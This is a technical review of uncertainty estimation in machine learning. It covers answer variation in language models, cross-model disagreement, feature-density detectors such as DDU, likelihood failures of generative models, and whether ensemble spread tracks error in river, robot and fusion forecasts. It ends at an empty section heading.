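Language models train on large collections of text in which some facts appear thousands of times and others once. Researchers often measure a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The studies below use this method to predict errors or identify ambiguity, but do not test whether it detects questions unlike the training text.

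A model's answers to a question can vary because the question has several correct answers or because the model is guessing. For example, a well-informed model may answer 1908, 1948 or 2012 when asked when London hosted the Olympics, and all three are correct. A model may also give a different year each time it is asked for the birth year of an obscure painter, because it doesn't have the answer. Ambiguous questions are common. They make up more than half of AmbigQA, a dataset built from real search queries. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that about 16 percent of questions in TriviaQA are also ambiguous, although the dataset was not designed to include them. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that uncertainty scores are worse at predicting errors when questions have several valid answers.

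The amount of variation in a model's answers does not show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second language model to decide whether one or both of these causes produced the variation. The paper checked these decisions by clarifying each question and measuring the uncertainty again. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on AmbigQA.

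| Cause assigned | Uncertainty before | After clarification | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 1.87 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Gap in knowledge | 1.90 | 1.44 | 24% |

The two groups began with almost the same uncertainty, so a threshold on variation would have treated them alike. The content of the answers contained some information about the cause, since clarification reduced uncertainty more where the second model had attributed it to the question. But clarification also removed a quarter of the uncertainty attributed to missing knowledge. Either many of those questions were ambiguous too, or clarifying a question supplies facts that help a model answer it.

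Repeated answers from one model cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on learning from unreliable data, therefore adds a comparison with other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) describe the method and its tests in more detail in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Their aleatoric term is one minus the average similarity in meaning among a model's own answers. Total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of a group of models. The epistemic term is the difference between the two.

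Suppose similarity is 1 when two answers are the same and 0 when they differ, and the group has five models, including the one under test.

| Situation | Own variation | Total | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always gives the same wrong year; the others each give a different year | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All models alternate evenly between two valid answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All models guess evenly among ten years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
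| The model and two others always give one valid answer; two always give another | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The method is meant for the case in the first row. In the third row, the answers are random guesses, but the epistemic term is still zero because the guesses count as the model's own variation. In the last row, the epistemic term is high although every answer is correct. The term therefore detects confident disagreement, which is only one form of missing knowledge and can also come from ambiguity.

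Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, they drew either ten answers from one model or two from each of the five. They measured AUROC with wrong answers as the positive class. Using total uncertainty instead of a model's own variation raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several documents, 0.14 on CoQA, where questions are part of a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older commercial models.

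As expected, the epistemic term was most useful for confident errors. Among the 5 percent of answers with the least variation, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The next table shows the models' accuracy on the 80 percent of questions with the lowest scores.

| Dataset | Own variation | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 59.5% | 53.2% | 60.2% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
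| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |

On AmbigQA, disagreement between models had by far the worst score on its own and added less than a point to the total. Across datasets, the epistemic term predicted errors best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (correlation 0.72). It did poorly on summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable. The method also needs models that do not share mistakes, and Hamidieh and colleagues note that similar training data could make models agree on a wrong answer.

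## Feature distance and input density as alternatives

Entropy, mutual information and variation among answers all measure uncertainty about the label. Another way to find unfamiliar inputs is to ignore the label and measure how closely an input resembles the training inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector in the label-noise experiments did this with distances. Another method is to estimate the density of the training inputs and flag inputs where that density is low, meaning that similar training inputs are rare.

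### Equal entropy, very different density

Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, called features, and classifies it as a shirt or a blouse. The first feature averages −1 for shirts and 1 for blouses. The second averages 0 for both, so it does not help distinguish them. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Half the training pictures show shirts.

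| Picture | Features | Entropy (nats) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shirt | −2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.049 |
| Blurred garment | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.097 |
| Plate of food | 0, 6 | 0.69 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Curtain | −2, 6 | 0.09 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The network's predictions for the blurred garment and the plate of food have the same entropy, because the first feature is equally consistent with both labels in each case. But the density is 66 million times as high at the garment as at the plate of food. Density is also low at the curtain, which the network confidently misclassifies as a shirt.

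The example assumes that the network keeps the second feature, although the classifier does not need it. If training discards that feature, the food and the blurred garment have the same features and so the same density. This is feature collapse, in which different inputs receive identical features (*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). Accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal the collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with two small networks that performed equally well, although the features of one had collapsed.

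### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues designed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) to get both density and entropy from a single network. It works as follows:

1. Constrain the part of the network that computes the features. The distance between the features of any two inputs should be at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the inputs. The lower bound counters feature collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from moving the features far. Two design choices encourage this: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.
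2. Train the classifier with cross-entropy as usual.
3. Run the training pictures through the finished network once and compute the mean and covariance of the features in each class. This gives one normal distribution (a Gaussian) per class. The density at features z is q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y), where q(y) is the share of class y in the training data.
4. For a new input, check the density first. If it is low, treat the input as unfamiliar and do not trust the class probabilities.
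5. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to tell clear inputs from ambiguous ones.

The method needs no OOD examples. The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that such a model generally cannot give both the best density and the best-calibrated probabilities. In a simulation in which 4 percent of labels were wrong, the Gaussians assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that label noise had made ambiguous.

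DDU was tested on the mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, with pictures of clothes as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The table gives the AUROC for three networks.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16, without residual connections | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, with both constraints | 0.83 | 0.999 |

Entropy worked about equally well in all three networks, while density ranged from worse than entropy to almost perfect. The networks differ in more than the constraints, so we cannot tell from the table alone what caused the improvement. In a more controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, removing spectral normalisation from a residual network lowered the AUROC for house numbers only from 0.979 to 0.961. Residual connections may therefore matter more. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty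 Methods* (2023) also attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to them.

In 2021, DDU looked like a cheap replacement for an ensemble. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it matched the total entropy of five networks on house numbers (0.979 against 0.977) and came close on CIFAR-100 pictures (0.913 against 0.921). A recent benchmark, by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, is less favourable:

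| Training data and OOD pictures | Ordinary network | DDU | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.777 | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.820 |

DDU still does well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is much worse than an ordinary network at detecting new classes that resemble the known ones. One likely reason is that the network computes 2048 features, while ImageNet has at most 1300 training pictures per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class without further assumptions. Hofman and colleagues also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so most of its features probably formed without the constraint. Gillis and Trappenberg report more generally that such single-network estimates are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

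### How much the constraint guarantees

A residual layer computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor of c, two inputs at distance d end up between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, ten such layers guarantee only that the final distance is between 0.001 and 58 times the original. If c is 1 or more, the lower bound disappears.

Real networks often exceed that limit. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales features during training, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained residual networks. The paper extends spectral normalisation to these layers. Even with this constraint, some collapse is unavoidable, because a ResNet-18 reduces the 3072 pixel values of a small colour photograph to 512 features, and no continuous function can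 do that while giving every possible picture its own features. This matters only if it affects pictures the system will receive.

The constraint also depends on a distance measure between inputs, which is difficult to choose for high-dimensional data, according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Moving a striped shirt a few pixels to the left can change more pixel values than replacing it with a plain blouse. A network that preserved pixel distances would therefore preserve many differences that don't matter.

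*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that limiting how much a network stretches distances makes collapse worse, because it concentrates the features around their mean. But concentration alone would not harm DDU, because if all features shrank by half, the fitted Gaussians would shrink with them and the ranking by density would stay the same. Detection suffers only when the differences that distinguish unfamiliar inputs shrink more than other differences.

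### Where wrong labels come back in

DDU uses the labels twice, to learn the features and to decide which pictures belong to each Gaussian, even though density does not measure uncertainty about labels. Wrong labels can cause trouble in the second step even if the features are perfect. Suppose a single feature averages −5 for shirts and 5 for blouses, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar object lies midway at 0. Suppose also that 20 percent of the labels in each class are swapped.

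| Training labels | Gaussian fitted to "shirts" | Density at a typical shirt | Density at the unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | mean −5, standard deviation 1 | 0.20 | 0.0000015 |
| 20% wrong | mean −3, standard deviation 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The mislabelled blouses shift the shirts' Gaussian towards the middle and make it four times as wide. This gives the object between the classes a higher density than a typical shirt, so the detector would rank the object as closer to the training data.

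Estimating density without labels and measuring distance to the nearest training images both avoid this problem, but they still rely on features that the network learned from the noisy labels. That may be why the nearest-neighbour detector that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested also performed worse when the labels were noisy.

Memorising wrong labels could damage the features themselves. Classifiers tend to give pictures of the same class nearly identical features, a pattern called neural collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* relates this pattern to feature collapse. If a network memorises a blouse mislabelled as a "shirt", it may place the blouse's features among those of the shirts. The Gaussian then stays narrow, but the features omit a visible difference, and they may omit similar differences in unfamiliar pictures.

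The digit experiment does not rule this out. Density worked almost perfectly there despite conflicting labels, but only the ambiguous digits had such labels, whereas annotators also mislabel clear images.

### The argument for modelling inputs and labels together

Aldomà and colleagues argue that a system should estimate the density of the inputs as well as the probabilities of the labels. They give three reasons. First, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both describe the label of a given input, and so presuppose that the input is valid. Second, this label uncertainty is limited, because disagreement between models is capped at ln M and all the models can share a confident error. Third, in their ensemble experiments, house numbers and difficult familiar pictures had similar entropies.

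From this they conclude that a third quantity is necessary. They call it domain uncertainty and express it through p(x | D), the density of the input x given the training data D. The product rule then combines it with the prediction:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D)

The product of a picture's highest class probability and its input density measures how plausible the input and the label are together. In one experiment, this score was computed with the true input density, and the pictures with the lowest scores were discarded. Accuracy on the remaining pictures was considerably better than with class probability alone. This result is an upper bound, since no deployed system has access to the true density and a learned estimate may be far from perfect.

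Aldomà and colleagues discuss the view that the density of photographs or text is too hard to estimate, so engineers should use feature distances or other substitutes. The researchers accept that estimating the density is hard and that more computation would not solve the problem, but they still want methods to approximate it. They suggest that the density could also be used to measure gradual changes, such as a camera slowly going out of focus, instead of only sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

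The joint probability also mixes different sources of uncertainty, as its proponents concede. In the shirt-and-blouse example, the clear shirt has a density of 0.049 and a highest class probability of 0.98, while the blurred garment has 0.097 and 0.5. Both products are about 0.048, although the first prediction is nearly certain and the second is a coin toss. DDU preserves this difference by keeping the two numbers separate. The argument for the joint probability supports measuring density, but it does not show that multiplying density by class probability is the best way to use it.

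### Unfamiliar pictures with a higher likelihood

The most direct way to estimate p(x) is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute its density exactly, and measured the average number of bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

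| Training data | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothes | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The difference of 1.07 bits is per value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3072 values. On average, the model's log density was therefore about 3300 bits higher for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 picture, which corresponds to a density roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and stopping training early did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 pictures.

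Part of the explanation is that the unfamiliar pictures vary less. Suppose that the 3072 values of a familiar picture are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of an unfamiliar picture have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar values lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest. Even under the exact distribution of the familiar pictures, the log density of an unfamiliar picture is on average 1152 nats higher than that of a familiar one. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as particularly common when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

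An unusually high density can therefore also indicate an unfamiliar input. In the same example, a familiar picture is almost always at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the mean, while an unfamiliar one is at about 28. A familiar picture is unlikely to be that close to the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a test that checks whether likelihoods are typical of the training data rather than high. The test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed.

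Li and colleagues reply that whether a picture is "typical" depends on what one measures. A uniform grey picture with every value at 0 is extremely atypical in its distance from the mean, but its average value is typical because the values of ordinary pictures also average about 0.

### Does density answer the right question?

Li and colleagues object to density as they do to entropy, because neither is the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), so knowing p(x) is not enough. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs of 1000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with equal numbers of each breed within a species. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would rate any dog as 100 times rarer than any cat, which is useless for detecting pictures of other animals.

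A worse density model can be a better detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far to the left gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to inputs further right. But if the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2, this wrong model would score 0.08, while the correct density would still score 0.86. The best detector therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, and when that can't be known in advance, the correct density remains a reasonable choice.

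Their experiments with features are harder to rebut. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the features, had an AUROC of 0.54. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely.

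This detector's errors on ImageNet had two main causes. Some familiar and unfamiliar pictures had indistinguishable features, and the distance included features that didn't help tell the two apart. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding these combinations requires the unfamiliar pictures, and the combinations that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

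The first kind of error fell slowly as models grew. Li and colleagues still put it at over 5 percent for the largest, which was trained on internet-scale data, and call it irreducible for any method that uses the features. That claim is too strong, because they measured the error with a linear classifier trained on both kinds of picture, and a non-linear detector might find differences it misses. The gap between the linear classifier and the best practical detector was large at every model size, so better use of existing features could still help.

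Density can still be useful, although the criticism by Li and colleagues explains why it has no general guarantee. DDU improved on an ordinary network in three of the four comparisons by Hofman and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found that pretraining on many varied classes generally improves detection, probably because the network learns features that its final task does not require.

### Novel inputs that the model gets right

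A model may correctly classify a novel input, such as an ape of an unfamiliar breed. Images from a hospital's new scanner may have low density under the distribution of the old data even though the model still classifies 95 percent of them correctly. Li and colleagues point out that people usually want a model to cope with such changes instead of flagging them, and that designers build networks to ignore them.

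Detecting new classes can conflict with classifying altered pictures of known classes correctly. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated pictures. It improved detection of most kinds of new class but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10 percent.

With the new scanner, a density-based alarm might flag all of the first 1000 images. Staff would have to check 950 correct predictions to find 50 errors. To find the errors with fewer checks, they would need a score that is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, and density was not designed to provide that.

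## Whether spread grows with error in corrupted images, forecasts and control systems

To show when predictions go wrong, predictive spread must follow the error, which it can do in two ways. Its ranking is good if predictions with a larger spread tend to have larger errors. Its scale is good if the spread is about as large as the typical error. In five invented forecasts of a river's flow, in cubic metres per second, the spread has a perfect ranking but a bad scale.

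| Forecast | Spread | Error | Error ÷ spread | Spread × 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| E | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 21.0 |

The spreads put the forecasts in the same order as the errors, so the rank correlation is 1. But a town that prepared for an error of 5 on forecast E would face one of 25. Multiplying every spread by 4.2 makes the root-mean-square spread equal the root-mean-square error over the five forecasts. The spread is then twice the error for A and still too small for E. (Single errors also vary by chance, so real studies compare averages over many predictions.)

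Correct ranking is enough for deciding which predictions to check first, but error bars and comparisons with a fixed limit also require the spread to have the right scale. Young's linear ensembles had already shown that correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct scale, since their disagreement ranked inputs correctly but could have any size.

### Corrupted pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) reported what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, then tested them on pictures damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Blurring a picture of a truck doesn't change its correct label, so this is covariate shift, and accuracy can still be measured.

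For a classifier, scale corresponds to calibration. Suppose blurring the images lowers accuracy from 95 to 60 percent and mean confidence from 95 to 80 percent. The spread has grown, as it should, but the classifier is now overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the damage increased. At low intensities the methods had similar calibration errors, and at high intensities ensembles of ten networks did best. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or strong damage, so the ensemble's larger number of parameters does not explain the benefit.

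Temperature scaling, fitted on uncorrupted images, worked well for mild corruption, but its calibration error rose considerably as the corruption increased. It applies the same correction to every input, just as multiplying every spread by 4.2 does.

Variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight, was the least accurate method on ordinary handwritten digits but gave the best probabilities when the digits were strongly rotated or displaced. Choosing a method by its performance on ordinary digits would have ruled it out. Most of the methods were also confident about pictures that were not digits.

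The label-noise benchmarks use noisy labels with uncorrupted images. Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the images but not the training labels, so their results do not show whether noisy labels worsen calibration under shift.

### Warning of a mild shift

An uncertainty score is most useful as a warning if it rises while a shift is still small. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, compared methods that need only one network, along with dropout and ensembles. Their own method outputs a positive number for each class, representing the evidence for that class. Its epistemic score is the number of classes divided by the total evidence. With ten classes, a total of 100 gives a score of 0.1 and a total of 20 gives 0.5.

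They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), on a scale from 0 to 100, with ID pictures as the positive class. If pictures are accepted in order of increasing uncertainty, precision is the share of accepted pictures that are ID. The AUPR averages precision as the share of ID pictures accepted rises from 0 to 100 percent. Random uncertainty scores would give an AUPR of about 50 if ID and OOD pictures were equally common.

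On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best method's AUPR rose from about 59 at the mildest corruption to 80 at the strongest. If clean and corrupted images are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions of equal width, these values mean that the mildest corruption raises the average score by slightly less than 0.4 standard deviations and the strongest raises it by 1.2.

| Corruption | Rise in average score | Flagged, if the alarm also flags 5% of clean pictures |
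|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.37 standard deviations | 10% |
| Strongest | 1.2 standard deviations | 33% |

On these assumptions, an alarm that checks each picture separately would miss nine in ten mildly corrupted pictures and two in three strongly corrupted ones. An alarm that averages over many pictures could detect a much smaller rise. Ni and colleagues' single-network method scored 89 when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, so new classes were easier to detect than mild corruption. They used the standard training labels and did not test whether noise causes corruption to be missed.

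Missing a mild shift does little harm if the model still works. AUPR doesn't measure the model's errors, so it can't show whether this is the case. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* measured both errors and shift detection on simulated cars. It trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of fastbacks, then tested them on notchbacks, which have a fairly similar rear, and on estate cars, which do not. The table gives the error and spread of the pressure predictions as multiples of their values on fastbacks. The AUROC measures how well the average spread over all predicted quantities separates the new body style from fastbacks.

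| Body style | Method | Error | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | Gaussian process, total | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Notchback | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Notchback | Ensemble of five | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Estate | Gaussian process, total | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Estate | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Estate | Ensemble of five | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.88 |

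No method could distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but the pressure error had risen by only 4 or 5 percent. On estate cars, the errors were larger and detection was better. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.88 although its spread grew by only 11 percent, because even a small increase is enough for ranking if it is consistent. In every row, the spread grew less than the error. Noisy labels cannot explain this, since the simulations contain no random noise.

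### Rivers in flood

Floods are rare in historical records, and forecasts matter most during them. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks to predict the daily flow from 269 river catchments in western Canada. The inputs were temperature, precipitation and fixed features such as slope and glacier cover. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The training data covered 1980 to 2005, and the test data covered 2013 to 2022.

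The spread ranked errors well, but much of that ranking reflected the larger errors at larger flows. Discarding the tenth of the predictions with the widest spread lowered the root-mean-square error to 29 percent of its original value. An ideal ranking, by the actual errors, would have lowered it to 14 percent. Discarding the tenth with the highest predicted flow, which requires no measure of uncertainty, lowered it to 35 percent.

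To test the scale of the ensemble's spread, Gallant and Wilson divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread. They adjusted this ratio so that it would be 1 if the true flow behaved like one more ensemble member's prediction.

| Test days | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 |
| Second-highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.4 |
| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 |
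| Highest tenth of measured flows | 5.8 |
| Measured flow above the 99th percentile of the training years | 10.4 |
| Measured flow above the maximum of the training years | 17.9 |

The last three rows probably exaggerate the problem. A day is more likely to have one of the highest measured flows if its forecast was too low, so sorting by measured flow puts more of the badly forecast days at the top. Sorting by predicted flow avoids this, and the ratio then stops rising in the top tenth. The 18-fold figure is based on 603 of about 878,000 daily values, and there is no equivalent figure sorted by predicted flow. Still, the ratio was above 1 in all 269 catchments. Catchments where the spread ranked errors better tended to have a slightly worse scale, so a good ranking score did not mean that the scale was accurate.

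The training data contain noise, especially at high flows. Gauges record the water level, and hydrologists convert it to a flow using a curve that they have to extrapolate for floods. Each network outputs only a single flow, so the disagreement between networks does not account for this noise. The ratio of error to disagreement would therefore exceed 1 even if the disagreement matched the networks' own error exactly.

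Constant noise could not produce the observed pattern. Suppose the noise is always 5 and the disagreement, which is correct, rises from 1 to 10. The total error then rises only from 5.1 to 11.2, so its ratio to the disagreement falls from 5.1 to 1.1. The cause must be either noise or errors shared by all ten networks, and it must grow faster than the disagreement. Errors in the weather data could be one such cause, because every network receives the same weather data.

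Gallant and Wilson did not test whether noise causes the increase. They argue that it cannot explain all of it because errors in measured high flows are usually within 10 to 20 percent. But the effect of those errors depends on their size relative to the spread. If the spread on an extreme day were 2 percent of the flow, a measurement error of 20 percent would by itself produce an error-to-spread ratio of 10. Adding artificial errors to the flow records and retraining the networks would help show how much noise contributes.

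### Why one correction factor cannot repair the scale

If the error were always three times the spread, multiplying the spread by three would fix it. The rivers do not allow this. Across the lower nine tenths of predicted flows, the relation between error e and spread s was close to

e = a × s^1.30

where a is a constant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 1.20 to 1.41. If one multiplies every spread by a factor c, the ratio of error to corrected spread is (a/c) × s^0.30. This still depends on s, and changing c raises or lowers the ratio by the same proportion everywhere. When the spread increases tenfold, the error increases about twentyfold. A factor that is right at the lower value therefore makes the spread half as large as it should be at the higher one.

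As a remedy, Gallant and Wilson propose a correction that depends on the flow. A forecaster can use the predicted flow, since the true flow is not yet known. However, the correction has to be fitted to past floods, and there are none to fit it to for flows higher than any on record.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* found a similar result with noiseless data in a second experiment, on airflow around aircraft wings. It trained networks on wing sections at angles between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees to the air and tested them up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. The spreads were rescaled with a correction fitted on ordinary angles, so they necessarily had the right scale at those angles. The next table shows how the corrected spreads performed at the new angles.

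| Method | Error ÷ corrected spread | AUROC for new angles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 4.7 | 0.91 (epistemic part) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.0 | 0.77 |

The method that was better at detection had worse error bars. Dropout's ratio was smaller partly because its predictions were already inaccurate at ordinary angles and had less room to deteriorate.

A constant correction factor can still be adequate for a moderate shift. In the car study, with a factor fitted on fastbacks, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals covered 94.7 percent of the values on estate cars, even though its pressure error had grown faster than its spread.

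### Forecasts built on earlier forecasts

In robotics, the required correction can change during a forecast. Engineers sometimes train a robot's controller inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The simulator forecasts many steps ahead by using each prediction as input for the next. One published simulator for a four-legged robot has five predictors, and training penalises the controller for actions whose results they disagree about.

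Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt this simulator and tested it on two recordings left out of training. For single-step forecasts, the average squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied, which means the errors were about 2.8 times as large as the spread. The five predictors share most of their network, which limits how much they can disagree. With five separately trained networks, the two ratios were 2.6 and about 1.6. The two recordings provide only four non-overlapping test sequences, too few for firm statistical conclusions beyond this sample.

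Singh also tested the original developers' trained model on all ten available recordings, some of which it may have seen in training. The disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for forecasts of up to 100 steps. The scale was far off, and the gap widened with the length of the forecast. For an interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction to contain the usual 68 percent of true values, the spread had to be multiplied by the following factors:

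| Forecast length in steps | Factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

Part of the increase comes from how the software runs the forecast. After each step, it averages the five predictions and gives all five predictors this average as their next input, which erases the differences between them. Suppose that every step adds an independent error of size 1 to each prediction. After 100 steps, five separate forecasts would typically be off by √100 = 10 and would differ from each other by a similar amount. If the software averages them after every step, they differ only by the errors of size 1 from the latest step, while errors in the average continue to accumulate.

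Running the five forecasts separately raised the share of true values inside the interval from 4.6 to 33 percent at 100 steps, but the interval should contain 68 percent.

A separate factor for each forecast length worked better than a single factor for all lengths. On the original model, the separate factors brought the coverage of the one-standard-deviation intervals close to 68 percent. At 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation intervals contained only 84 percent of the true values instead of 95 percent, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. On recordings new to the rebuilt models, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks.

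The simulator also has an output for the noise in its data, but training drives it towards zero whatever the noise is. The loss compares the true state y with a random draw from the predicted distribution. For a predicted mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is (m − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0. In the only test with known noise, which used artificial data and examined this output rather than disagreement, the output was 22 times too small. Singh did not vary the noise in the robot recordings, so the study does not show how much noise contributed to the gap between error and disagreement.

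### A fusion model whose spread kept up

Spread sometimes grows at least as fast as error. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields, tall, narrow plasmas can start to drift up or down, and the controller needs to know how fast the drift would grow. A physics program takes about three minutes to calculate this, which is too slow for control. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained networks that approximate the program's answer in 35 milliseconds. Their data combined plasma states from a real machine, Alcator C-Mod, with simulated states for a newer one, SPARC.

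The spread of a five-network ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.73 with an input's distance from the centre of the training data. The distance was based on general properties of the plasma, such as its current and shape, and accounted for how much each one normally varies. This is direct evidence that spread can increase as inputs become less familiar. But growth rates also range higher in the SPARC data, so the spread may partly follow the size of the predicted value, as it did for rivers.

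The spread also grew with the error. In the quarter of test cases with the smallest spread (below 5 per second), the average error was 3.1 per second. In the quarter with the largest spread (above 25 per second), it was 18.3 per second.

In a harder test, Kumar and colleagues trained the model only on C-Mod data and applied it to SPARC cases whose general properties overlapped with C-Mod's. The table compares this model with one trained on data from both machines.

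| | Trained on both machines | Trained on C-Mod only |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (per second) | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| Average spread (per second) | 7.6 | 24.3 |
| Cases flagged as unfamiliar | 12% | 67% |

Without SPARC training data, the error was 2.3 times as large and the spread 3.2 times as large. An alarm based on this spread would have gone off in two thirds of the cases from the new machine.

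Intervals that should contain 90 percent of the true values contained 89.2 percent on the familiar C-Mod data, but only 81.4 percent on the most extreme SPARC cases. Kumar and colleagues add that anyone deploying the model would first need to measure how many dangerous cases the alarm detects for a given number of referrals.

The labels come from the physics program, so they contain little random noise. The C-Mod inputs are reconstructed from magnetic measurements and do contain errors, which the intervals don't account for. Kumar and colleagues did not test how noise in the labels or inputs would affect the spread. Low label noise may be one reason the spread tracked the error well here, but the cars and wings also had noiseless labels, and their spread grew more slowly than the error.

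### Choosing which materials to study next

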